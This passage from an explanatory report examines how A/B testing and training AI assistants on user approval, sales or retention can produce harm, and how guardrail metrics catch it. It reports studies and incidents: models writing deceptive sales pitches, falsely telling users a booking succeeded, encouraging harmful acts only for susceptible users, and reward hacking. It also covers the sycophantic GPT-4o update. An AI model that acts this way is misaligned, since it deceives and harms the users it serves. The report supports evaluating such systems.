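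Eppo, which sells experimentation software, gives another reason why the summed gains from winning tests often exceed the total improvement: when changes interact, they tend to cancel part of each other's effect. For instance, two of Ash's promotions concerned the pacing of emotional depth, and the second may have had less left to improve. Testing each candidate against the latest incumbent measures what it adds to the earlier changes, but does not show whether an earlier change still helps after six more have followed.

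### Keeping some users on an older version

A holdout avoids most of these problems. The company keeps a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for months and compares them with everyone else. Nobody picked this comparison because it looked good, so there is no winner's curse to correct. It measures the combined effect of all the changes, including fading and interactions between them, so the company doesn't have to multiply a series of uncertain gains.

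Sigerson and colleagues recount a two-year test in which Facebook took a random group of users and removed some of the rules that pushed clickbait and other low-quality material down their feeds. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A company that ran the test for only a month would have removed the rules for everyone.

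Slingshot has no holdout on Ash's original prompt because, according to Zhu and colleagues, company policy forbids keeping users on a prompt "we have strong conviction is worse". People who use Ash may be in distress, so leaving some of them with worse help to get a better estimate would be hard to justify, and could not be justified if the prompt had a serious safety fault.

It is weaker for most of the changes in the table. After the first cycle, the new prompt had an estimated 88% chance of being better, without allowing for the winner's curse. Any strong conviction that it was better would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the clinicians' judgement. All the test evidence was also about next-day retention, which may not reflect how much Ash helps. Medical researchers consider it ethical to assign patients at random when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better,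 and it is uncertain whether people recover faster with the eighth prompt than with the first. Slingshot already accepts a similar uncertainty whenever it gives users a new candidate prompt that may be worse.

If 30% of users return the next day, about 2,100 people on the original prompt and as many on the latest would be enough to detect a 13% gain four times out of five. Surveying both groups about their symptoms would also help show whether retention is a fair stand-in for recovery. The company could limit the risk by setting an end date, giving safety fixes to both groups, and moving everyone to the better prompt if one group did clearly worse.

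Besides the ethical problem, holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version, and users in the holdout miss out on real improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing new features in stages, warns that companies often run holdouts for a long time and end them without learning anything. It recommends them only for a clear purpose, such as checking whether a large effect on an important business metric lasts. A claimed 13% rise in retention from seven successive prompts would justify one, but the holdout would measure only their combined effect and could not show which prompt was responsible.

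Slingshot has no controlled comparison between the first prompt and the last, so it cannot tell directly whether the total gain is closer to 4% or 23%, or whether it lasts beyond the next day. It also has no comparison group that would reveal harms too slow to appear in 48 hours, such as users gradually coming to rely on Ash in place of other people.

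## Harmful behaviour that outcome optimisation has produced

A 48-hour test can miss harm that builds up over months, but tuning on outcomes has also produced bad behaviour quickly enough for people to notice. The evidence comes from experiments with simulated users and from live assistants that Meta and OpenAI trained partly on what their users liked.

### Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

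A simulation lets researchers train a model to sell and see how it changes without misleading real customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon, the model wrote two one-paragraph sales pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty shoppers, who read both pitches, commented on them and chose which product to buy. Each shopper was assigned a character, sometimes a fictional one such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

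The researchers trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like the pitch most shoppers chose and discards the other pitch. Text feedback does this and also trains the model to predict the shoppers' comments, which may help it learn why a pitch won.

The instructions always told the model to stay true to the product description. To find out whether it did, El and Zou had GPT-4o review pitches for another 1,024 products and flag anything that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. In a small validation, GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on 18 of 20 pitches.

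| Model and training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

According to the study's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback increased them by 5.9% and 14.0%. The sales gain is the amount by which the trained model's share of head-to-head choices exceeded 50%. The shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so the result does not show whether a shop would sell more in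 total.

The 14.0% rise is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27 out of 1,024. These figures are averages of three runs of the GPT-4o check. In two of the runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The entire difference came from the other run, in which the rate rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. Llama's increase may therefore be due to chance.

Qwen's rate rose more in relative terms. Training made its pitches slightly less honest, but they won hardly any more often than the untrained model's pitches.

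A second set of experiments somewhat strengthens the evidence. The shoppers in this set were described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area, and text feedback raised Llama's rate of misleading pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%. Across both sets, the rate rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of shopper, and the average went from 1.7% to 2.1%. This suggests a small real effect, though the eight results are not independent because the combinations share the same untrained models.

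El and Zou also trained the models to win simulated votes and likes. The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts. With text feedback and the original shoppers' characters as the audience, the share containing figures that were not in the news article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the posts received more likes. With the second type of audience, Qwen's posts also encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less often after training.

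One of the sales examples shows how a false claim can help a pitch. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that this detail was made up. A real buyer might notice when the case arrived, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's reactions could therefore discourage such claims.

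The researchers tested the pitches on people, though without real purchases. They showed 38 survey participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The survey result is less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and about 19 people judged each pair. It still suggests that the simulated shoppers and real people prefer similar wording, but it does not show that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

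When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's automatic safeguards rejected the election task but allowed the sales task.

### Customers who cannot walk away

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined whether simulated customers leave without buying, as real ones can. It used 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these chats, 793 ended in a payment. At up to three points in a chat, a language model generated the customer's next message from the real conversation so far. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale, from resisting to deciding to buy.

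The simulated messages showed about the right level of interest for customers who went on to pay, but too much for those who never paid. Customers who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. Typically, a real customer said they were busy and stopped replying, while the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones.

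Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This removed most of the bias on average, but it made customers who really did buy seem too reluctant, because the simulator showed less interest overall without distinguishing which customers would lose interest.

Training a model on simulated customers like these would reward pitching and pressure too much. Experiments with simulated buyers may therefore exaggerate how much training on real sales would reward these tactics, at least when customers can easily leave. Chen did not train a sales agent to check this, and parents seeking a match for their adult children may not behave like people shopping for sofas.

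### Bargaining for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to repeating the sales experiment with money as the outcome. Two language models bargain over household goods such as rice or soap. In each round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Each side has a price limit. For example, a buyer who can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00 should not pay more than that.

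The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise profit, with no reward for deception. Another model rated how honestly the traders described their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. A model trained as the seller got higher prices but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, while one trained as the buyer got lower prices and its score fell by 0.35. Honesty also fell in tests on more expensive goods that training had not included.

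With one of the two training algorithms, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit. The buyer therefore lost money on average and would have done better to shop elsewhere.

This supports the concern that a model can become less honest when it learns only from profit. However, a false claim about one's lowest price is a familiar bluff in haggling and usually less serious than a false claim about what a product is made of. Five models without this training, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, already scored only about 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty when they knew the other side's limit but the other side did not know theirs. The buyer that lost money was a small model that offered more than its own limit, which few human shoppers would knowingly do. When the researchers removed the written messages, the trained seller's prices stayed high, although it closed far fewer deals. Much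 of its advantage therefore came from aggressive price demands.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to behave badly with a small minority of users and well with everyone else. Dishonesty of this kind is harder to notice than dishonesty that affects everyone. Their experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B, a small model even by 2024 standards. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards replies that earned approval and away from those that didn't, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

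In one setting, users told the model about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sensible advice, but the researchers made 2% of them approve of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The background information about these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged them to give in to their temptations but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It did the same when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

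No one instructed the model to look for susceptible people. But when two groups of users reward different replies, the model gets the most approval by telling the groups apart, and any clue in the conversation can help it do that. Ordinary personalisation works the same way, as when an assistant gives a beginner a longer explanation than it gives an expert.

In another setting, every user was easy to deceive. Users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give poor feedback when the model reported the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Users approved of these responses before they could discover the truth, so developers might reduce the problem by collecting feedback after the outcome is known.

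The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped in some settings but failed in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training, so the tests did not detect its harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

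At the furniture shop, each arm of the A/B test has about 4,000 chat users a month. If 2% of them are susceptible, that is 80 people. Suppose a new policy pressures only these 80 and raises the share of them who buy from 8% to 40%. The share of all chat users who buy then rises from 8% to 8.64%, which the test records as an 8% relative gain. If an employee checks for problems by reading 50 randomly chosen chats, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a susceptible customer.

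Williams and colleagues set the share of simulated users who would reward harmful replies at 2%, so their experiment shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real people resemble them. They did not test real users, partly because doing so could have harmed them. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite another group's user study, in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading the raters about factual questions and computer code.

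The later experiments on sales pitches and bargaining confirm that training on choices or profit can make a model less honest. They did not test whether a model learns to target a minority of users, so the evidence for that remains weaker.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's assistant developed a milder fault while talking to real users. Han and colleagues trained it to favour replies that a reward model predicted users would mark with a heart. Their live test compared three versions of the assistant, each with at least a million user messages. The versions differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

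| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score before the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The true gain in the middle arm could be from about 1% to 19%, while the gain in the most strongly trained arm was clearly larger than chance would explain. But hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The same version said "bye" in about 2,100 more replies per 100,000. Some of these goodbyes were probably appropriate, but others ended conversations for no reason. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

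In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so saying goodbye raised the assistant's predicted hearts. Researchers call this reward hacking, or raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Unnecessary goodbyes annoy users and work against Meta's interest in keeping them engaged, so the company had good reason to fix the problem. If Meta had trained the assistant on conversation length, reward hacking might have led the assistant to put off every goodbye instead. A company that measured success by engagement would be less likely to see that as a fault.

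Some of the other changes Han and colleagues found could matter more. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. According to the study's summary, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the detailed results show that both scores fell. The live test did not measure whether users were better off.

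### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented failure in a live assistant involved ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

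OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

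Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests mostly gave good results, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model, judging by their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update despite their concerns because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

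By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

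People may like hearing that their idea is brilliant, and an A/B test that records each user's reaction separately will count that as a success. ChatGPT's flattery became obvious once users posted its answers online. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

### What came out later

The soggy cereal example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation also reports several things that the company's account leaves out. Four employees said that the update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure for the ChatGPT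 team. Slingshot AI also uses next-day retention to choose prompts for Ash, but it first runs the check for sycophancy that OpenAI lacked.

The two accounts also differ on internal warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. If they are right, the testers had already identified the problem when the company decided to trust its metrics.

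Withdrawing the update did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which had improvements in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep. But the March version was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A check that compared each new version only with the previous one could have missed that the previous one was already too sycophantic.

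According to a Wall Street Journal article, training on user preferences went well beyond the April update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a passage on how GPT-4o learned from users' choices between two answers, a comparison ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals scored little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, so greater ability in those areas was apparently not what users liked about them.

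The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, the chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling his family about his intentions. These cases show that agreeable answers can be dangerous for people in distress, who may be too few to affect the average result of an A/B test. They do not show how much harm the April update caused, because it was the default for only a few days, the cases occurred over a longer period, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway.

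In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Zhu and colleagues cite the opposite pattern for Ash. Neither pattern proves that use caused the outcomes, but together they suggest that a company should not assume that more use is good for its users.

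In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some of them were protesting. The protests show that people can strongly prefer a more agreeable assistant, but they don't show whether it was good for them.

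More details may emerge from official investigations. In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### How much of the evidence concerns purchases

The simulations are good evidence that training caused the harmful behaviour, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after it. Their main weakness is that the simulated users determined which behaviour was rewarded, and those users were either unusually willing to keep listening or, in the case of the susceptible 2%, designed to approve of harm.

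Meta and OpenAI had real users, but trained their assistants on hearts, ratings and preferred answers. HH won its tests partly because of return visits. Meta's result is clearer because its three arms differed only in the weight given to hearts. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its explanation of how much the ratings contributed is partly a judgement.

These results may not apply to purchases, since buyers have money at stake but may not discover a false claim until weeks after the sale.

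The most direct evidence comes from Javo, a sales assistant tested on 100 websites. Tannenbaum reports that its training used 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in real conversations. In each pair, training favoured the message that was followed by progress towards a sale, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, over the one after which the customer stalled or left. Only 17.4% of the conversations in the training data had a recorded outcome, so Javo learned more from signs of progress than from completed purchases.

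In the live trial, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no assistant. Among people who used the chat, conversion was 21.6% higher than with a general-purpose model given the same tools and instructions. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company had set in advance. This suggests that an assistant can learn to sell better without a large increase in those particular harms.

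However, the company that sells Javo ran the trial. It also gave the model 34,000 training examples of what not to do, such as inventing discounts or product features, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. So the trial does not show what training on sales would do without these precautions. Counting returns also misses purchases that buyers regret but keep.

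No published independent live experiment appears to have tested whether training an assistant on completed purchases makes it deceive or pressure buyers more. Assistants can steer customers towards sponsored goods, but when a company has told them to, the steering is not evidence of what outcome tuning does.

An individual company would struggle to detect a small increase in deception. Suppose training raised the share of misleading replies from 2.28% to 2.60%, as text feedback did for Llama. By the usual rule of thumb, a company would need to check about 37,000 conversations in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 4,000 chats per arm each month, the furniture shop would need more than nine months, even if it checked every one.

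## Setting guardrail metrics and stopping rules

Even if a company cannot detect every small increase in deception, it can set a limit on each harm and decide how sure it must be that a new version stays within that limit. A guardrail metric is a measure of harm with such a limit. A version that exceeds the limit does not replace the current one, regardless of how much it sells.

### Five decisions before the test

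Suppose the furniture shop wants to test the prompt that recommends one sofa after two questions. Before any visitor sees it, the shop should:

1. list the ways in which the prompt could raise sales and leave customers worse off, using past complaints, refund reasons and chat transcripts;
2. choose a measure for each harm;
3. set a limit for each measure, which can be a ceiling or a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening relative to the incumbent that the shop will tolerate;
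4. decide which breaches keep the prompt from becoming the incumbent;
5. decide which breaches end the test early, and name someone with the authority to end it.

The plan might look like this:

| Possible harm | Measure | Limit | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sofa does not suit the buyer | Returns within 30 days of delivery | 2 points above the incumbent | No promotion |
| False statements about size, stock or price | Share of sampled replies that contradict the catalogue | 1% | No promotion |
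| Pressure | Share of sampled replies that push again after a clear refusal | 0.1% | No promotion |
| Regret without a return | Survey of random buyers after three months | 5 points fewer who would buy the sofa again | Restore the old prompt |
| Invented discounts | Any confirmed case | None | Stop the new prompt that day |

The limits should reflect how bad each harm is. A rise of two percentage points in the return rate means one more returned sofa in every 50 orders, and the shop can decide whether higher sales are worth that. It has to decide before it sees the results, because afterwards a manager who likes the sales figures can easily conclude that three points would have been acceptable too.

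### Finding no harm and ruling it out

Suppose customers return 44 of 1,100 sofas sold under the incumbent (4.0%) and 58 of 1,155 sold under the new prompt (5.0%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. The new prompt fails the shop's guardrail because the test has not ruled out a rise of two points. The shop could still report that it found no significant harm, since the difference is not statistically significant.

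If the shop launches whenever it finds no significant harm, it is more likely to approve a bad prompt with a smaller test, because a small test rarely detects harm. Under a non-inferiority test, the new prompt passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. The shop then tends to keep the existing prompt when the test is too small, which gives anyone who wants to launch a new one a reason to run a larger test.

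This protection can be expensive. If the two prompts have the same return rate *r*, an 80% chance of passing takes about

16 × *r*(1 − *r*) / *M*²

orders per arm, where *M* is the margin. With a return rate of 4% and a margin of two points, that is about 1,500 orders, or six weeks of sales at the furniture shop. With a margin of half a point, it is about 24,600 orders, or nearly two years of sales. A small shop has to accept a wide margin on returns or rely more on measures that it can take from every chat.

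Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines such tests into one recommendation. Spotify's rule recommends launching a change only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, clearly improves;
- every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test;
- no metric clearly gets worse, even by less than its margin;
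- checks on the experiment itself find no fault, such as one arm receiving more users than it should.

The third condition matters in large tests. If returns rise by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the new prompt is significantly worse but passes a half-point margin, and Spotify's rule would block it.

Adding guardrails makes it harder to approve a harmless change. If each of ten unrelated guardrails has an 80% chance of passing when nothing is wrong, all ten pass together only 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that each test therefore needs a higher chance of passing. To keep the overall chance at 80% with ten guardrails, each needs about a 98% chance, which takes roughly twice as many users as 80% would. A company that ignores this will often see good changes fail and may be tempted to drop the guardrails. Using only a few guardrails that correspond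 to serious harms works better.

### When higher sales can outweigh a guardrail

Some companies subtract a penalty for harm from the gain in sales. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that proposes and tests changes to product recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. It scores each finished test by adding up the gains in the main metrics and subtracting any falls in the guardrail metrics, multiplied by a penalty. If the penalty is two and all metrics have equal weight, a 5% rise in sales outweighs a 2% fall in a guardrail metric. The software also rejects proposals before a live test if it predicts that they will violate a guardrail, but this prediction can be wrong.

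The software tested five strategies in turn, each on 10% of live traffic. The table shows the second and the fifth, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Strategy 2 | Strategy 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (main metric) | +2.6% (0.2 to 4.9) | +4.8% (2.4 to 7.3) |
| Watch time | −0.03% (−0.20 to 0.13) | +0.08% (−0.08 to 0.23) |
| Livestream sales | −1.14% (−2.51 to 0.24) | +0.81% (−0.43 to 2.05) |
| Sales across the platform | −0.12% (−0.78 to 0.55) | +0.19% (−0.38 to 0.76) |
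| Orders across the platform | −0.09% (−0.41 to 0.24) | +0.29% (−0.01 to 0.59) |

Strategy 2 raised sales while all four guardrails fell, and Strategy 5 raised sales and all four guardrails. This suggests that a company that keeps looking can find a change that increases sales without the side effects. The evidence is weaker than the direction of these changes suggests, because all eight guardrail intervals include zero. A non-inferiority margin gives a clearer answer. If Kuaishou had allowed each guardrail to fall by at most 1%, Strategy 2 would have failed only on livestream sales, and Strategy 5 would have passed on all four guardrails.

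These guardrails protect Kuaishou's other sources of revenue from the feature under test. None of them measures whether shoppers were happy with what they bought, and more watch time may be bad for some viewers. A company can therefore meet all its guardrails without protecting users.

### A prompt that Slingshot rejected

Slingshot's guardrails for Ash, which cover sycophancy and safety, do concern users. Safety violations include offering a diagnosis nobody asked for, claiming false credentials and giving unsafe advice about suicide. Zhu and colleagues give the results for the fourth cycle:

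| Version | Safety violations | Sycophantic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| "Conversational brevity" | 0.010% | 13.78% |
| "Affirm what is" | 0.025% | 2.16% |
| "Depth pacing & jargon ban" (promoted) | 0.014% | 2.41% |

The brevity prompt had acceptable retention but about five times the incumbent's rate of sycophancy, so Slingshot barred it. It could have passed a rule based only on retention. It could also have passed a rule whose only guardrail was safety, because it had the lowest violation rate of the four prompts. This may be because short replies leave less room both for unsafe advice and for disagreeing with the user.

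The sycophancy guardrail worked because the rise, from 2.72% to 13.78%, was large enough to detect with about 90 independent messages per arm. The safety figures are much less informative. If the software had checked 50,000 messages from each arm, the four rates would correspond to between 5 and 13 violations per arm, a spread that chance could easily produce.

Zhu and colleagues do not give a numerical margin for either guardrail. If any increase counted as doing worse, "Affirm what is" would have failed on safety, possibly because of a few messages. If only a statistically significant increase counted, the guardrail could miss a doubling. Publishing the margin would show which of these errors Slingshot chose to risk.

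### The Javo trial

The most detailed public set of guardrails for a sales assistant comes from the trial of Javo. Between 1 May and 30 September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites. On 80 of the sites, 20% of visitors got no assistant, 40% got Javo and 40% got an assistant built on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. Both assistants had the same chat window, greeting, catalogue tools and filters. The other 20 sites already had human chat staff, who formed a fourth arm.

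Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no assistant, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. The plan stated that this would count as a success only if every guardrail held:

| Guardrail | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns per order | 4.0% | 4.1% (no assistant) | 0.5 points above no assistant |
| Booking cancellations | 11.9% | 12.2% (no assistant) | 0.5 points above no assistant |
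| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no assistant) | 0.05 above no assistant |
| Unsupported claims, share of audited replies | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2) | 1.0% |
| Pressure tactics, share of audited replies | 0.01% | 0.05% (GPT-5.2) | 0.1% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 (GPT-5.2) | None |

For the audit, reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 conversations from Javo, 2,000 from GPT-5.2 and 1,000 from human staff, without knowing which arm each came from. They also read every conversation that a visitor had complained about or that software had flagged. They compared each claim with the site's data for that day, so "Only 2 rooms left" was a violation if 14 were available.

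The company checked the guardrails every week, using sequential tests to allow for the repeated looks, but did not analyse sales until the end. An assistant had to stop on a site in any of three situations:

- it made unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of conversations;
- complaints exceeded three times the site's earlier rate;
- a reviewer judged that a single incident risked serious harm to consumers.

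Each assistant had only about 200 conversations a week on an average site, so one unauthorised offer was enough to exceed the first limit. Unauthorised discount offers led to pauses on two sites, for a total of five days. Tannenbaum does not name the assistant involved, but it was probably the one built on GPT-5.2, since the audit found no unauthorised offers by Javo. Visitors to the paused sites stayed in their original arms for the analysis, which is good practice because leaving them out would remove an assistant's worst days from its results.

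#### How far to trust the results

Tannenbaum gives no intervals for the guardrails, although the plan defines most of them by the upper end of an interval. Rough calculations suggest that the guardrails held. If 2.2% of visitors bought something, as the plan assumed, the trial had more than enough orders to rule out a half-point rise in returns. The figure for pressure tactics is the least certain. Javo's conversations had a median of eight messages, so the sample contained roughly 8,000 of its replies, and 0.01% of those is about one. The true rate could be as high as 0.07%, which is just inside the limit.

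Auditors also labelled cases in which the assistant kept pushing after a clear refusal, but this category had no limit and the results do not include its rate. This is arguably the most important omission, since an assistant can sell more by pushing repeatedly without saying anything false.

Some of the sales figures fit together poorly. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. If it was also 10.0% higher than with no assistant, GPT-5.2 must have changed revenue by

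1.100 / 1.169 − 1 = −5.9%.

An assistant can put customers off, but it is surprising that a capable model with the same catalogue and greeting would cost the sites 6% of their revenue. Tannenbaum does not report a direct comparison between GPT-5.2 and no assistant.

The 16.9% rise in revenue is also hard to reconcile with the 21.6% rise in conversion among chat users. Visitors who never opened the chat had the same experience in both arms, so any difference in revenue should come from chat users. For both figures to be right, chat users would have to account for 78% of all revenue, unless Javo's customers also placed larger orders. On the plan's assumptions, chat users would account for about 29% of orders, and revenue would rise by about 6%. The plan's own forecast was a rise of 1% to 4%.

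The comparison with human staff has a smaller inconsistency. The plan allowed Javo's conversion among chat users to be up to 10% lower than the staff's, but the margin given in the results is 7%. Conversion was 0.5% higher with Javo (interval −5.0% to +6.0%), so Javo passes under either margin. But a margin protects against wishful interpretation only if it stays fixed, and readers can't check when this one changed.

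An independent registration of the plan would have settled that question. Tannenbaum claims no registration or outside ethics approval, although an appendix refers to a "registered plan". Many of the sites also came through the founder's clients and contacts. The trial is a useful model for designing guardrails, and its results indicate that a large increase in returns or complaints is unlikely on these sites. Someone who does not sell the product still needs to confirm the exact sales gains.

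### Harms too rare to count

Even careful guardrails can miss harm that occurs in a tiny share of replies. In Ash's fourth cycle, 0.018% of the incumbent prompt's messages contained safety violations. Detecting a doubling to 0.036%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 131,000 independent messages per arm, in which the company would expect about 24 violations from the incumbent and 47 from the new prompt.

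Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so the required number is higher. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between violations in the same conversation, it is about 250,000. Some clustering is likely in practice. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that risky replies in a set of long conversations occurred close together far more often than they would by chance.

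A company can learn more from fewer messages by simulating situations where violations are likely. Slingshot could write several hundred messages from imaginary users in crisis and test both prompts on them. If the incumbent mishandles 5% of these, about 430 replies per prompt are enough to detect a rise to 10%, without putting real users at risk. The test would show which prompt handles a crisis worse, but not how often users would encounter the problem.

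Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft used this approach to study eight behaviours that may lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting the assistant as a substitute for other people, and promising always to agree with the user. For each behaviour, they used software to write 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it. Even so, only 2.7% of the resulting labels were positive, partly because the researchers checked every reply for all eight behaviours.

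They chose to measure behaviour because the company usually cannot see the harm itself. One affectionate reply may be harmless, but a hundred may deepen a lonely person's dependence, and the chat log does not show which is happening. The same approach suits a shop, which can check a transcript to see whether the assistant falsely claimed that stock was low, even though it cannot tell whether the customer will regret buying a sofa.

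Targeted sampling also makes it cheaper to check real conversations. Akpinar and colleagues built a detector with two stages:

1. A simple classifier scores every reply and passes on any that might show one of the eight behaviours. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of known cases.
2. A large language model judges the replies that the classifier passed on, with three separate judgements and a majority vote.

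On WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the first stage reduced the work for the second by 97.1%. On a separate test set with human labels, 86% of the detector's alarms were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. It did much worse on claims of emotion. One person supplied all the labels, so these accuracy figures depend on how that person interpreted the definitions.

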